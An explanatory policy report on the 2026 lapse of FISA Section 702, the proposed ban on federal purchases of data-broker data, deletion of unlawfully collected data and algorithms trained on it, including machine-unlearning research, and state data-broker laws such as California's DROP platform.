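In arguing to renew Section 702 without a warrant rule, the government first points to how much it relies on the programme. It credits Section 702 with contributing to more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). That is a good reason to keep collecting foreigners' messages, but a much weaker reason to let the FBI search them for Americans without a warrant, because the figure does not separate out what those searches contributed.

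The government has better arguments about the searches themselves. Suppose foreign hackers discuss breaking into an American hospital. The FBI might search for the hospital's name to learn their plans and warn the hospital. The hospital has done nothing wrong, so the FBI would have no probable cause to show a judge. In 2025, 786 of the FBI's search terms, about one in nine, were mainly meant to protect the American concerned. A search that finds nothing can also show that a traveller with a suspicious name and itinerary is not the terrorist the analyst was looking for.

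Supporters can also point out that Congress has already tightened the rules. The 2024 renewal made 56 changes, and the FBI has made far fewer searches since. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that the two sides disagree on how to interpret the numbers. The fall is consistent with the reforms working, although much of it came before 2024. It also suggests that the FBI used to make many searches it did not need.

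Critics object that the government reads Americans' private messages without having to justify it to a judge. They cite searches that were misuse, or at least had little to do with foreign spies. The Record reported that the FBI had used the data to look for information on January 6 defendants, the George Floyd protests of 2020 and a member of the House Intelligence Committee. The EFF argues that Congress should either require the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' communications or let Section 702 lapse.

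Critics can also cite the official figures. In 2025 the FBI used 3,934 search terms for Americans who were targets or subjects of its investigations, more than half the total. Protecting victims cannot justify most of those searches, and the bureau is most likely to have evidence to show a judge in such cases.

How much work a warrant rule would create depends on when the FBI would need the warrant. Only 28% of its searches for Americans in 2025 returned any Section 702 data, down from 38% the year before. If agents needed a warrant only to read what a search had found, the FBI would have had to seek at most about 2,100 warrants in 2025, and fewer with exceptions for victims and emergencies. That maximum is several times the 278 probable-cause orders the surveillance court issued that year, so the court would probably need more judges or staff. The burden looks manageable, which was much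 harder to say when the FBI was making millions of searches a year.

A warrant rule would not protect foreigners. An agency could still search for a French journalist's messages without a warrant as long as it was looking for foreign intelligence, even if the journalist was not its original target.

### Why reformers tied the purchase ban to Section 702

Buying data and collecting it under Section 702 are separate powers. Under Section 702 the government can compel a company to cooperate, while a broker sells data willingly. Agencies using Section 702 must target individual foreigners and may not collect in bulk, whereas a commercial location database is bulk data. Section 702 also requires a yearly court review, records of searches and published statistics, and none of these requirements applies to ICE's licence for Webloc.

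Reformers linked Section 702 searches and commercial data purchases partly because agencies could use either one to get around limits on the other. If Congress required a warrant to search for an American's messages but left purchases alone, an agency could still buy records of that person's movements, and perhaps their browsing history, from a broker. Purchased data can reveal much of the same information about whom someone meets and where they go, though it can't replace the text of an email.

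The other reason is tactical, since many members thought the renewal was necessary. Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date, so its supporters have to keep winning votes to renew it. Agencies can keep buying data for as long as Congress does nothing.

A weakness of the tactic is that letting Section 702 lapse does not stop purchases, so the reformers could block the renewal and still not get the ban. The tactic also made the ban's prospects depend on arguments over terrorism, foreign intelligence and, later, a presidential appointment.

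### The votes in April

House Republican leaders announced in March that they would bring up an 18-month extension of Section 702, then delayed it until mid-April, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The White House wanted a "clean" extension, one that changed nothing else in the law. A House bill, H.R. 8035, would have provided that.

Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican sponsor of the Government Surveillance Reform Act, proposed the purchase ban as an amendment in April. The House usually debates a major bill under a special rule, a resolution that sets debate time and determines which amendments can get a vote. The rule did not allow Davidson's amendment, so it never came to a vote. He had some reason to think it could pass, because the House had passed a similar ban two years earlier.

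On 17 April an attempt to renew Section 702 failed in the House by 200 votes to 220. With three days left before the deadline, Congress extended it to the end of the month. Members could vote no for many reasons, including the length of an extension or the lack of a warrant rule, so opposition to the renewal does not by itself show support for a purchase ban.

The House passed a renewal bill on 29 April by 235 votes to 191, but it still had not voted on Davidson's amendment. That bill did not become law. Congress instead agreed on a short extension, described as 45 days, which moved the deadline from 30 April to 12 June.

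### The spending bill

The purchase ban made more progress in a bill to fund federal agencies that was unrelated to Section 702. The House Appropriations Committee added the ban to that bill on 13 May.

Spending bills are attractive for this purpose because Congress has to fund the government every year. A limit in such a bill usually forbids an agency to spend the bill's money on something, which suits a ban on purchases well. But the limit normally applies only to the agencies that the bill funds, so other agencies could keep buying from brokers. It also lasts only for that year unless Congress renews it.

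After the committee's approval, the House, the Senate and the president would still have to accept the final bill. The ban had evidently not become law by 12 November, when a coalition of civil society groups was still asking Congress to close the data broker loophole. Even so, the committee's vote showed that the ban could win support when it was considered separately from the dispute over foreign surveillance.

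### The lapse of 12 June

By June the renewal was tied to a dispute over who would run the intelligence agencies. Democrats had opposed an extension since President Trump announced that Bill Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, was his choice to oversee the agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). They argued in part that a surveillance programme with so few outside checks depends on the people in charge of it.

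Some Republicans had doubts about Pulte too. Senate Majority Leader John Thune told reporters, "We don't need a weaponized DNI," meaning a Director of National Intelligence who would use the office for political ends. McDaniel (2026) reported that attempts to extend Section 702 failed repeatedly in both chambers that week. Members left town on Thursday 11 June. That afternoon Trump named a federal prosecutor, Jay Clayton, as his nominee for the permanent post, but said Pulte would still serve as acting director "for a short while".

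EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) noted that the House had failed to pass an extension that morning and did not expect to vote again until 23 June. Section 702 lapsed at the end of Friday 12 June, for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008.

Privacy campaigners had wanted Congress to reject a renewal without reforms, and Congress did not renew the law. But the dispute over Pulte seems to have determined the timing, so the lapse is poor evidence that a majority in Congress supported a warrant rule or a purchase ban.

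The lapse also repealed the rest of FISA's Title VII, including Sections 703 and 704, which required the government to get a court order based on probable cause to target Americans abroad. Orders already in force under those sections continue, but without new legislation Americans overseas may end up with less protection than before.

### Why collection continues until March 2027

The repeal did not end collection under Section 702. Under the 2008 law that created the section, any order, authorisation or directive issued before it expires "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" of that document. The surveillance court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, so collection can continue until about 17 March 2027.

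The court's order was still secret in early December, so the date comes from what lawmakers, congressional aides and advocacy groups have said. There is little reason to doubt it, because both supporters and opponents of Section 702 accept that the court approved a year of surveillance in March, and the court had approved the previous year's main certifications on 18 March 2025. In April, Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the administration to publish the order within 15 days. The Congressional Research Service reported that the administration had not done so by 22 June.

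Some commentators wondered whether phone and internet companies would keep cooperating after the statute expired. A company might argue that it no longer had to obey, or fear that its customers could sue it for handing over their messages. The Congressional Research Service explains that neither reason for refusing looks strong, because the transition rules keep existing directives in force and preserve the companies' protection from lawsuits. If a company refuses, the government can ask the surveillance court to compel it, and the court can hold the company in contempt if it still refuses.

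The Protect America Act of 2007, a temporary forerunner of Section 702, also provides a precedent. It expired while a company was resisting a directive issued under it, and in 2008 the surveillance court held that the directive remained in force and that the court could still enforce it. The higher court that upheld the decision did not address the surveillance court's power to hear the case, so the Brennan Center is a little too confident in saying that this resolved the matter. However, the wording of the present transition rules supports the same conclusion.

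Senate Judiciary Committee Chairman Chuck Grassley acknowledged these safeguards but thought Congress should not have relied on them. News From The States reported that he warned of "a dangerous assumption that the program will function seamlessly". A lawsuit by one large company could interrupt part of the collection even if the government eventually won. On 6 June Grassley and Cotton had asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies identify the targets they might lose, look for other ways to monitor them and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap.

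Once the certifications expire, the government would generally have to go back to asking the court for individual orders under the original FISA, with probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2025 it had 606 targets under such orders and 349,823 under Section 702. Many of the Section 702 targets might not qualify for individual orders, because a foreigner can have useful intelligence without working for a foreign power. FISA also lets the president approve some surveillance without a court order, but this mainly covers communication channels that only foreign powers use, which is far too narrow to replace Section 702.

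The March deadline is therefore much more serious than the June deadline. The June lapse gave reformers less leverage than they may have hoped because agencies could continue collecting and searching much as before while Congress argued.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

In November, after the midterm elections, supporters of Section 702 turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Republican Senator Mike Rounds told Politico the plan was to attach the renewal to the bill before the end of the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

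Negotiators from the House and Senate combine their two versions of the defence bill, and members then normally vote on the whole compromise, without amendments. If the negotiators added a renewal of Section 702, there would probably be no separate vote on a warrant rule or a purchase ban, and a member who wanted either would have to vote against the entire defence bill to object.

Democrats won the House in the election, which puts Representative Jim Himes in line to chair its Intelligence Committee. Himes supports Section 702 and has been one of the intelligence agencies' firmest allies in Congress, but he expects his party's majority to insist on changes. He urged Congress to renew it in the lame-duck session because "it's going to be a very different 702" if the next Congress does so. Warner has also pushed for a lame-duck renewal. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to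 Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that privacy advocates accuse both men of defying the voters.

Himes's remark suggests that the main advantage of acting in December is to avoid the limits that a new majority might impose. There is still a respectable case for acting early. New members arrive in early January and will have only about ten weeks before the certifications expire. That is not long, given that Congress failed to agree on a full renewal between March and June. The outgoing members are also still entitled to legislate. But they could use the defence bill to pass a short extension and leave the argument over warrants to their successors.

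The Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress in November asking it to restore Section 702 and warning that delay would endanger people in the United States and troops abroad. Collection was continuing when they wrote, so their warning is more convincing about what could happen after March than about what was happening in November.

On 12 November the EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. They wrote that adding it without adequate debate and a vote would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure". They want a warrant or other court order before any search for Americans' private messages, and an end to the data broker loophole. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026) reported that the groups also asked Congress to keep the renewal out of other must-pass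 bills. Reformers had hoped that the pressure to pass a renewal would help them get a ban on government data purchases. They now feared that their opponents would use the pressure to pass the defence bill to get a renewal without that ban.

The negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page carries the House's defence bill, H.R. 8800, but no compromise text. On 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still treated the contents of the compromise as an open question. It also raised the possibility that the government could apply for a new certification before March. The Congressional Research Service's analysis suggests instead that, unless Congress passes a new law, the authority for surveillance under Section 702 ends when the present certifications do.

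## Deleting unlawfully collected data and the algorithms trained on it

A purchase ban would not remove the data agencies already have. In August 2024, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was still using phone locations from a programme it had ended the year before. In their fourth request, the attorneys general ask Congress to make agencies delete unlawfully collected data about private individuals, together with "any algorithms trained or used to make high stakes decisions" using that data.

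The request covers algorithms because a trained model still works after its training data is deleted. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until the model's answers fit the data. An agency could delete all the location records and still keep a model that had learned from them. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that fully removing illicit data therefore requires removing the algorithms too.

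### Two readings of the request

The request covers any algorithm that an agency used with unlawful data to make high-stakes decisions. It may also cover every algorithm that an agency trained on such data, but the words "high stakes decisions" could limit that group too. In that case, an agency could keep a model trained on the data if it used the model only for less important decisions.

Suppose an agency trains two models on unlawfully obtained phone locations. One predicts queues at border crossings, and the other scores people for detention. The broad reading would require the agency to delete both models, while the narrow reading would require it to delete only the one that scores people. The letter's grammar allows either reading. The attorneys general also leave "high stakes" undefined, which would matter much more under the narrow reading.

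Both readings would require an agency to delete software that learned nothing from the data, which the signers probably did not intend. For example, if an officer used a general language model to pick deportation targets from an unlawful dataset, the agency would have to delete the model, even though it may only rent access and have no copy to delete.

The word "unlawfully" matters more than either ambiguity, because agencies say their purchases are legal. If Congress granted the fourth request without the first, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could probably keep all the data it has saved from Webloc.

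The location data that three Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agencies bought without privacy assessments is a possible exception, because a court might call that unlawful collection. The agencies would answer that the E-Government Act required an assessment before the purchase but did not make the data illegal to hold. Congress could avoid the argument by listing the violations that require deletion and saying whether a new ban applies to data that agencies bought before the ban.

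### What the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy

The attorneys general cite one Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order, against the broker Mobilewalla, but none of the four orders closest to their request.

The earliest of the four concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data about Facebook users and their friends through an app. In its *Final Order* of November 2019, the FTC told the company to destroy the data and any work product that came even partly from it, including "any algorithms or equations". The company also had to name everyone it had shared the data with. But it had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, and Research Live (2019) reported that the order's effect was unclear.

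Everalbum ran a photo storage app and developed face recognition technology. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covered the company's models as well as its face embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a face. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. The FTC required it to destroy the data and the "affected work product". *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022) explains that this meant models or algorithms developed even partly with the children's information.

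| Company | What it had to destroy | Deadline | How the FTC could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Data from the Facebook app and anything derived from it | 10 days after the order took effect | Sworn statement; access to documents and computers |
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts; face embeddings made without consent; models developed with users' biometric data | 30 days for photos and videos; 90 days for the rest | Sworn statements; power to demand records and interview willing staff |
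| WW International (2022) | Children's data collected without proper consent; models developed with the app's data on children | 90 days for models | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Images collected for face recognition; algorithms and other products developed from them | 45 days for images | Annual certification by the chief executive |

The Rite Aid order most resembles what the attorneys general want, because the pharmacy chain used its system to make decisions about people. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees acting on them followed customers, searched them and called the police. According to the HIPAA Journal, the order also gave the company 60 days to identify everyone who had received the images and tell them to delete their copies. The attorneys general's fourth request contains no similar requirement, although a vendor such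 as Penlink may hold the main copy of the data an agency uses.

Three of the four companies settled, and the fourth, Cambridge Analytica, did not oppose the FTC's motion. The orders are useful models for drafting, but they leave open whether a court would uphold algorithm deletion against a company that fought it.

They also relied heavily on the companies' own word. Everalbum, which later renamed itself Paravision, gave deletion one sentence in its first-year compliance report, stating that it had sent the FTC the required confirmations on time. In the report, the company did not give the number of models or explain how it found them. Because a false sworn statement is a crime, the person signing it has a strong reason to be careful, but could still be honestly mistaken about where the data went.

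Paravision also reported that it still sold face recognition to businesses and governments and had trained its current products on other images, and it described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world. Losing the old models evidently did not ruin the company, but it may have had time to prepare replacements because it had closed its photo app in September 2020, months before the order took effect.

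### The FTC's orders since 2024

In December 2024, the FTC applied a similar remedy to location data in its case against Gravy Analytics and Venntel, the broker that had supplied CBP and ICE. It required the companies to delete their historic location data and any "data products" they had developed from it. They could keep data if people had consented, or if they de-identified it or made it non-sensitive. The commissioners unanimously approved the final order in January 2025 (FTC, 2025).

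Since then the FTC has used algorithm deletion less. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos and demographic data to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition models. The settlement required no deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that data and algorithm deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although he did not rule out any option.

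Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data anyway, and nine days later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on it. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) puts the number of photos at 3 million. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. The data was by then about twelve years old, and the company had worked for the US military in the meantime. Deleting the models could stop their further use but could not undo what customers had already done with them.

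In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho approved the FTC's settlement with Kochava, another location broker. The *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) gives Kochava 90 days to either de-identify old location data collected without clear consent or make it non-sensitive. It does not require the company to delete models.

The FTC still seeks data deletion. In December 2025 it approved a proposed order requiring an education company to delete unnecessary student records, according to National Law Review's *FTC Settles With Illuminate for Data Breach of $10M Students' Data* (2025). Older orders may be less secure, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review them and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order* reports that the first order cancelled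 under that plan was against the seller of an AI writing tool.

### Why these orders do not reach federal agencies

The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC act against "persons, partnerships, or corporations". A federal agency is not a partnership or corporation in the ordinary sense, and courts presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The FTC could therefore order Venntel, but not CBP, to delete location data.

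An FTC order can require a vendor to notify its customers. Gravy Analytics and Venntel had to tell customers who had received historic data in the previous three years that the FTC required the data to be deleted, de-identified or converted into a non-sensitive form. An agency that received such a notice would learn of a problem with the data, but the notice would not oblige it to act.

The orders also contain exceptions for government. The Kochava order's definition of precise location data excludes data used for federal agencies' national security purposes, which include "internal security". Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum could keep material they would otherwise have had to destroy if a government agency requested it. These two exceptions were probably meant to preserve evidence, but neither is limited to that purpose. A statute based on these orders would need a narrower exception,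 or one agency could ask another to keep data that should be destroyed.

### Taking data out of a model

Before deleting anything, an agency has to find out which models were trained on the data. That requires a record of the datasets and versions used in each round of training, and of any later models built from those models. If an analyst used one of these models to label examples for a new model, the new model also came partly from the unlawful data. Agencies with poor records may struggle to do this, and auditors found most of the early federal AI inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

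The surest remedy is to delete the model and train a new one without the unlawful data. This might take minutes for a small program that scores people on a few dozen facts. Training a large language model from scratch can take months and cost many millions of dollars, but an agency is more likely to have adapted someone else's model with its own data. In that case, it could delete the adapted version and adapt the original again without the unlawful data.

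Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the computation needed for retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each, and combines their answers, for example by a vote. With 20 equal parts, removing a record requires retraining only one small model, which is about 5% of the original training. But each small model learns from less data, so the combination may be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

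The saving disappears quickly if the unlawful records are scattered. If they are spread at random over 20 parts, the expected share of the training to be redone is:

Share = 1 − (1 − 1/20)ⁿ

Here n is the number of records to remove. One record gives 5%, ten give about 40% and fifty give about 92%. A broker's dataset can contain millions of records, so removing it would affect every part unless the agency had put the whole dataset in a single part. The method works well only if the agency keeps each source separate before anyone knows which will turn out to be unlawful.

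In approximate unlearning, a developer adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it, so that it stops giving answers based on the unwanted data, while trying to preserve its other abilities. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the information may still be in the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models treated this way and found that they retained, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers rounded the parameters to save memory, a routine step known as quantisation, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding reversed much of it.

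In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Shengyuan Hu and colleagues report that a little more training on related public material could recover information that unlearning was supposed to remove. For example, training a model on general information about the Harry Potter books could make it reproduce passages from them.

Both experiments used language models and text, so the results may differ for a model trained on phone locations. They are still a good reason to require strong evidence before accepting approximate unlearning as deletion. Even if approximate unlearning worked perfectly, it might leave an agency with some benefit from breaking the law, such as a better general ability to predict where people go. The FTC's orders required destroying whole models, which also removes that benefit.

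### Models that only search the data

Much of this difficulty disappears when a general model only searches a database. The model reads the records it needs to answer a question, and its parameters do not change. Deleting the database removes the model's access to the records, unless someone has saved the conversations or used them for later training.

The agency would also have to delete what the software produced from the data, including profiles, risk scores, saved search results and any numerical index used to find similar records. The Everalbum order is a good precedent because it listed face embeddings separately from photos and models.

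This is the more likely situation now. The documented federal tools that use purchased data mostly search it, and there is no public evidence that ICE has trained a model on Webloc's records. For such tools, it may be enough to delete the data and everything derived from it about particular people. Also requiring the agency to discard the general model would burden the agency without protecting anyone.

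### What the Government Surveillance Reform Act would destroy

U.S. Congress' *HR 7901* (2026), the House version of the Government Surveillance Reform Act, imposes a narrower duty. Title II requires a federal law enforcement agency to destroy data it received from another government body's prohibited purchase, and protected people's records it finds in a larger compilation. It has no equally clear rule for a dataset the agency itself unlawfully bought, though a court might treat such a dataset as a compilation.

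Title II does not mention models or algorithms. Its definition of personal data includes inferred facts about a person, so the duty to destroy would cover a profile or an individual's risk score. A model's parameters usually do not identify a particular person, so an agency could argue that it may keep the model unless the model can reproduce someone's records.

Using the model would be harder to justify, because the agency may not use "any information derived from" data from another body's forbidden purchase. A court could reasonably decide that this covers what a model learned from the data, and the bill also bars the use of derived evidence in investigations and trials. The agency might then be able to store the model but not run it. If Congress wants the model destroyed, it could borrow the Everalbum order's wording to require deletion of "models or algorithms developed in whole or in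 part" with the data.

### Cost, secrecy and proof

Under the words "in whole or in part," an agency would have to delete a model trained mostly on lawful records if even a small amount of the data was unlawfully collected. The agency would lose useful work along with the benefit of its violation. A looser test would cause problems too, because someone would have to decide how much the unlawful data had contributed, and the agency would know far more about that than anyone else. The strict rule also gives agencies a reason to check their data before training.

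Proving deletion is the more serious problem. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training with or without a given record can produce practically the same parameters. An inspector therefore cannot prove deletion from the finished model alone, and would also need the training records, the list of datasets and the computer logs. The attorneys general do not say who should carry out the inspection. An inspector general could, with staff cleared to examine classified systems, but two of the recommendations from the DHS audit were still open almost three years later. Congress could also require a sworn statement from a named official, as the FTC did, to make that official personally responsible for its accuracy.

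People whose data an agency used could rarely check for themselves, because they would not know that the model existed. The bill lets people use unlawfully bought data in a lawsuit over the violation, but quick deletion could destroy that evidence before they find out and sue. Federal records law also restricts what agencies may throw away, so Congress would have to say whether the duty to delete data or the duty to keep records comes first.

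The Everalbum order is a workable model. It let the company keep material needed for pending litigation, but required it to list under oath what it had kept and why, and to confirm deletion within 30 days of the end of its obligation to keep the material. For an agency, Congress could also prohibit using the retained copy for anything except the case.

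## Regulating data brokers and the role of the states

A purchase ban would restrict only federal buyers. In their fifth request, the attorneys general also ask Congress to regulate data brokers by requiring more transparency and giving consumers more control, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

Rules for brokers could protect people from buyers that a purchase ban does not cover, such as stalkers. They could also reduce what agencies can buy, because a broker cannot sell a record it has deleted. Transparency alone would do much less, because a broker could register, disclose that it sells phone locations to federal agencies, and keep selling them.

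The New Mexico Department of Justice and its partners praise the data broker laws of Vermont, Texas, Oregon and California. They also suggest adding to federal law powers to audit companies and limits like those the FTC imposed on the broker Mobilewalla, but they do not say exactly which rules they want.

### Four state laws

All four states make data brokers register every year and pay a fee, but they define "broker" and "personal data" differently. Francis (2026) compared their definitions in *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation. The differences matter for phone location data, which brokers often label with an advertising ID rather than a name.

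| State | Who counts as a broker | Does the law cover locations labelled only with an advertising ID? | Main duties besides registering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont (from January 2027) | A seller of data about people who did not intend to deal with it | Yes; the definition includes data linked to a person's device | Keep data secure; check buyers |
| Texas | A company that handles data it did not collect directly from the person | Perhaps only if the company combines them with data that points to a person | Keep data secure; disclose data practices |
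| Oregon | A seller of data about people who were never its customers or users | Probably, if someone could reasonably associate them with a person | Few |
| California | A seller of data about people who did not intend to deal with it | Yes | Delete data on request; disclose sales to governments; independent audits from 2028 |

None of the four laws clearly covers a weather app that sells its users' locations, because the app gets the data from people who chose to use it. A company that collects locations through its code inside the app has no such relationship with those people. *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), a notice from California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, gives such a company as an example of a broker. New Jersey closed part of the gap in 2026 by requiring businesses to register if they sell their own customers' data to brokers.

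Vermont's new requirement that brokers check their buyers is the most unusual of the four states' rules. A buyer will have to identify itself, state its purpose and certify that it will not use the data for anything else. The broker must verify the buyer's identity and refuse the sale if it has reasonable grounds to think the buyer will break the law or has misstated its purpose. These checks might catch a stalker or a front company for a foreign government. They would probably not stop ICE, which could truthfully say that it wants the data for law enforcement.

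### A request through California's deletion platform

Californians have had a legal right since 2020 to make companies delete their data, but few used it against brokers they had never heard of. Close to 150 of the roughly 570 brokers registered in California reported receiving no deletion requests in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026).

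California's Delete Act of 2023 replaced hundreds of separate requests with one. The state privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains most of the process:

1. The person proves, through a separate state system, that they live in California. DROP keeps only the result.
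2. The person enters details such as a name, email address and phone number. They can add the advertising ID of their phone and the identification number of their car.
3. DROP hashes these details, which means turning each one into a scrambled code. The same detail always produces the same code.
4. At least once every 45 days, each broker downloads the lists of codes, hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches.
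5. If it finds a match, the broker must delete everything it holds about that person, apart from exempt data. If the match points to several people, the broker can keep the data but must stop selling it.
6. The broker reports the result to DROP, where the person can see it. The broker must delete the data again if it later reacquires it.

The duty to delete covers any inferences the broker has drawn about the person, according to *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026) by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which helped bring about the Delete Act. A broker that claims an exemption must tell the regulator which provision it relied on.

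Hashing hides the details, but it protects phone numbers less well than longer, less predictable information. There are only about ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a broker that knows the hashing method could in principle hash them all and learn which numbers were on the list.

DROP may work worst for the phone location data that most concerns the attorneys general. A location broker may know a phone only by its advertising ID, and many people will leave that optional field blank in their DROP request. A company that holds months of their location data could then respond "record not found."

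The exemptions also leave a good deal of data on sale. Brokers can keep information from public records, information that people gave them directly, and data covered by certain credit reporting and financial privacy laws. They can also keep what they reasonably need for security or to comply with the law. An investigator could still buy an address that came from a property deed. A request also does not apply to copies that a broker has already sold, so an agency can keep the records it has saved.

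Sign-ups have grown faster than some brokers expected, from about 325,000 by July to more than 550,000 by early October, or roughly 1.4% of the state's population. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that 99% of participants had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. More than 650 brokers were registered by then. The figures are good evidence that the matching works on a large scale, but they do not show which kinds of data were deleted.

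### Enforcement in California

A broker that fails to register in California faces a fine of $200 a day. The fine for failing to delete personal data is $200 a day for each request, so a broker that ignored 10,000 valid requests could owe $2 million a day.

The fines so far have been much smaller, and most were for failing to register on time. In August and September 2026 CalPrivacy announced penalties of $116,490 for LocateSmarter, $52,400 for Cybba and $36,400 for SalesIntel Research, according to Rutan & Tucker's *California Data Broker Developments*. LocateSmarter's penalty also covered breaches of the state's opt-out rules. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists Delete Act cases against six companies between June and August. Brokers had only just begun processing deletion requests by then, so it is too early to judge how the agency will punish brokers that ignore the requests.

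Brokers that never register are a harder problem, because DROP does not send them anything. The agency's deputy director of enforcement, Michael Macko, told its board in May that he was not convinced every broker had registered, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026). Webloc's suppliers are still unidentified, so nobody outside the trade can check whether they are registered.

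### The federal law on foreign adversaries

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 is the main federal law aimed specifically at data brokers. It bars them from making sensitive data about Americans available to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to entities those countries control. Sensitive data includes precise locations, health information, browsing history across websites and whether a person serves in the armed forces. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation.

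The act does not restrict sales to anyone else, including American companies and federal agencies. It also does not cover companies that sell data they collected directly from people.

Enforcement has been light even within these limits. In February 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 13 brokers offering information about people's military status, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026). Francis found that the commission had not started a formal case under the act by July.

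California's registry has given the FTC possible leads. *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, names 33 brokers that had told the state they sold or shared data with governments or companies in the four countries. Seven of them later said their entries were wrong. Even an accurate entry would not prove a violation, because the registry does not record what data was sold or shared and the federal act covers only sensitive data.

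A Justice Department rule finalised in January 2025 also bars sales of large sensitive datasets to those four countries, Cuba and Venezuela, even if the data is anonymised or pseudonymised. The department evidently thinks such data is dangerous in foreign hands, which is hard to reconcile with ICE's earlier defence that its phone data was "anonymized".

### Mobilewalla and the abandoned broker rule

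Mobilewalla, a broker based in Georgia, bought time-stamped phone locations and licensed them to other companies. The FTC brought a case against it in December 2024, alleging among other things that it had tracked residents of domestic violence shelters. The final order of January 2025 bars Mobilewalla from selling sensitive location data and from misrepresenting how it collects and uses personal information.

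The order defines sensitive locations with a list that includes clinics, places of worship, union offices, schools, shelters, military sites, political protests and places that serve LGBTQ people. It binds only Mobilewalla, so a competitor can sell the same kind of records unless another law or order stops it. This is the best argument for putting such limits in a statute, as the attorneys general propose.

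The FTC's later settlement with Kochava, reached in May 2026 after four years of litigation, gives them another argument. The settlement's list of sensitive places is shorter, leaving out prisons, union offices, protests and places that serve LGBTQ people or particular ethnic groups. A statute would make the list depend less on who runs the commission and how hard each company fights.

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to bring data brokers explicitly under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on information that businesses use to decide whether someone can have credit, insurance or a job. Companies covered by that law may generally supply reports only for purposes it permits. The Consumer Data Industry Association objected that the bureau lacked enough data to justify the rule, and that the rule would disrupt police work and fraud prevention. The bureau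 withdrew the proposal in May 2025. The rule would probably have restricted financial records more than phone locations, which businesses less often use to judge applicants.

States have brought many of the cases since then. Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity in 2025, alleging that they secretly collected driving data through phone apps and that Arity failed to register as a broker. In May 2026, General Motors agreed to pay California $12.75 million over allegations that it sold drivers' locations and driving data to brokers. The Governor of California (2026) counted more than a dozen state enforcement actions against brokers.

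### People with confidential addresses

The letter's example of people fleeing abuse concerns private buyers of data, so a ban on federal purchases would not protect these people. State address confidentiality programmes, which also serve survivors of sexual assault and stalking, usually provide a post office box as a substitute address. The attorneys general warn that a buyer could combine that address with other data to work out roughly where a survivor lives, works or shops.

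They do not explain how, and the box by itself may reveal little. The greater danger is that the box number can link records. For example, a survivor might give a shop the box number and a mobile number when joining its loyalty scheme. A broker could link the mobile number to the phone's advertising ID, and the phone's locations would show where it was each night. An abuser who knew only the survivor's name could then use the shop's record to find the survivor's street.

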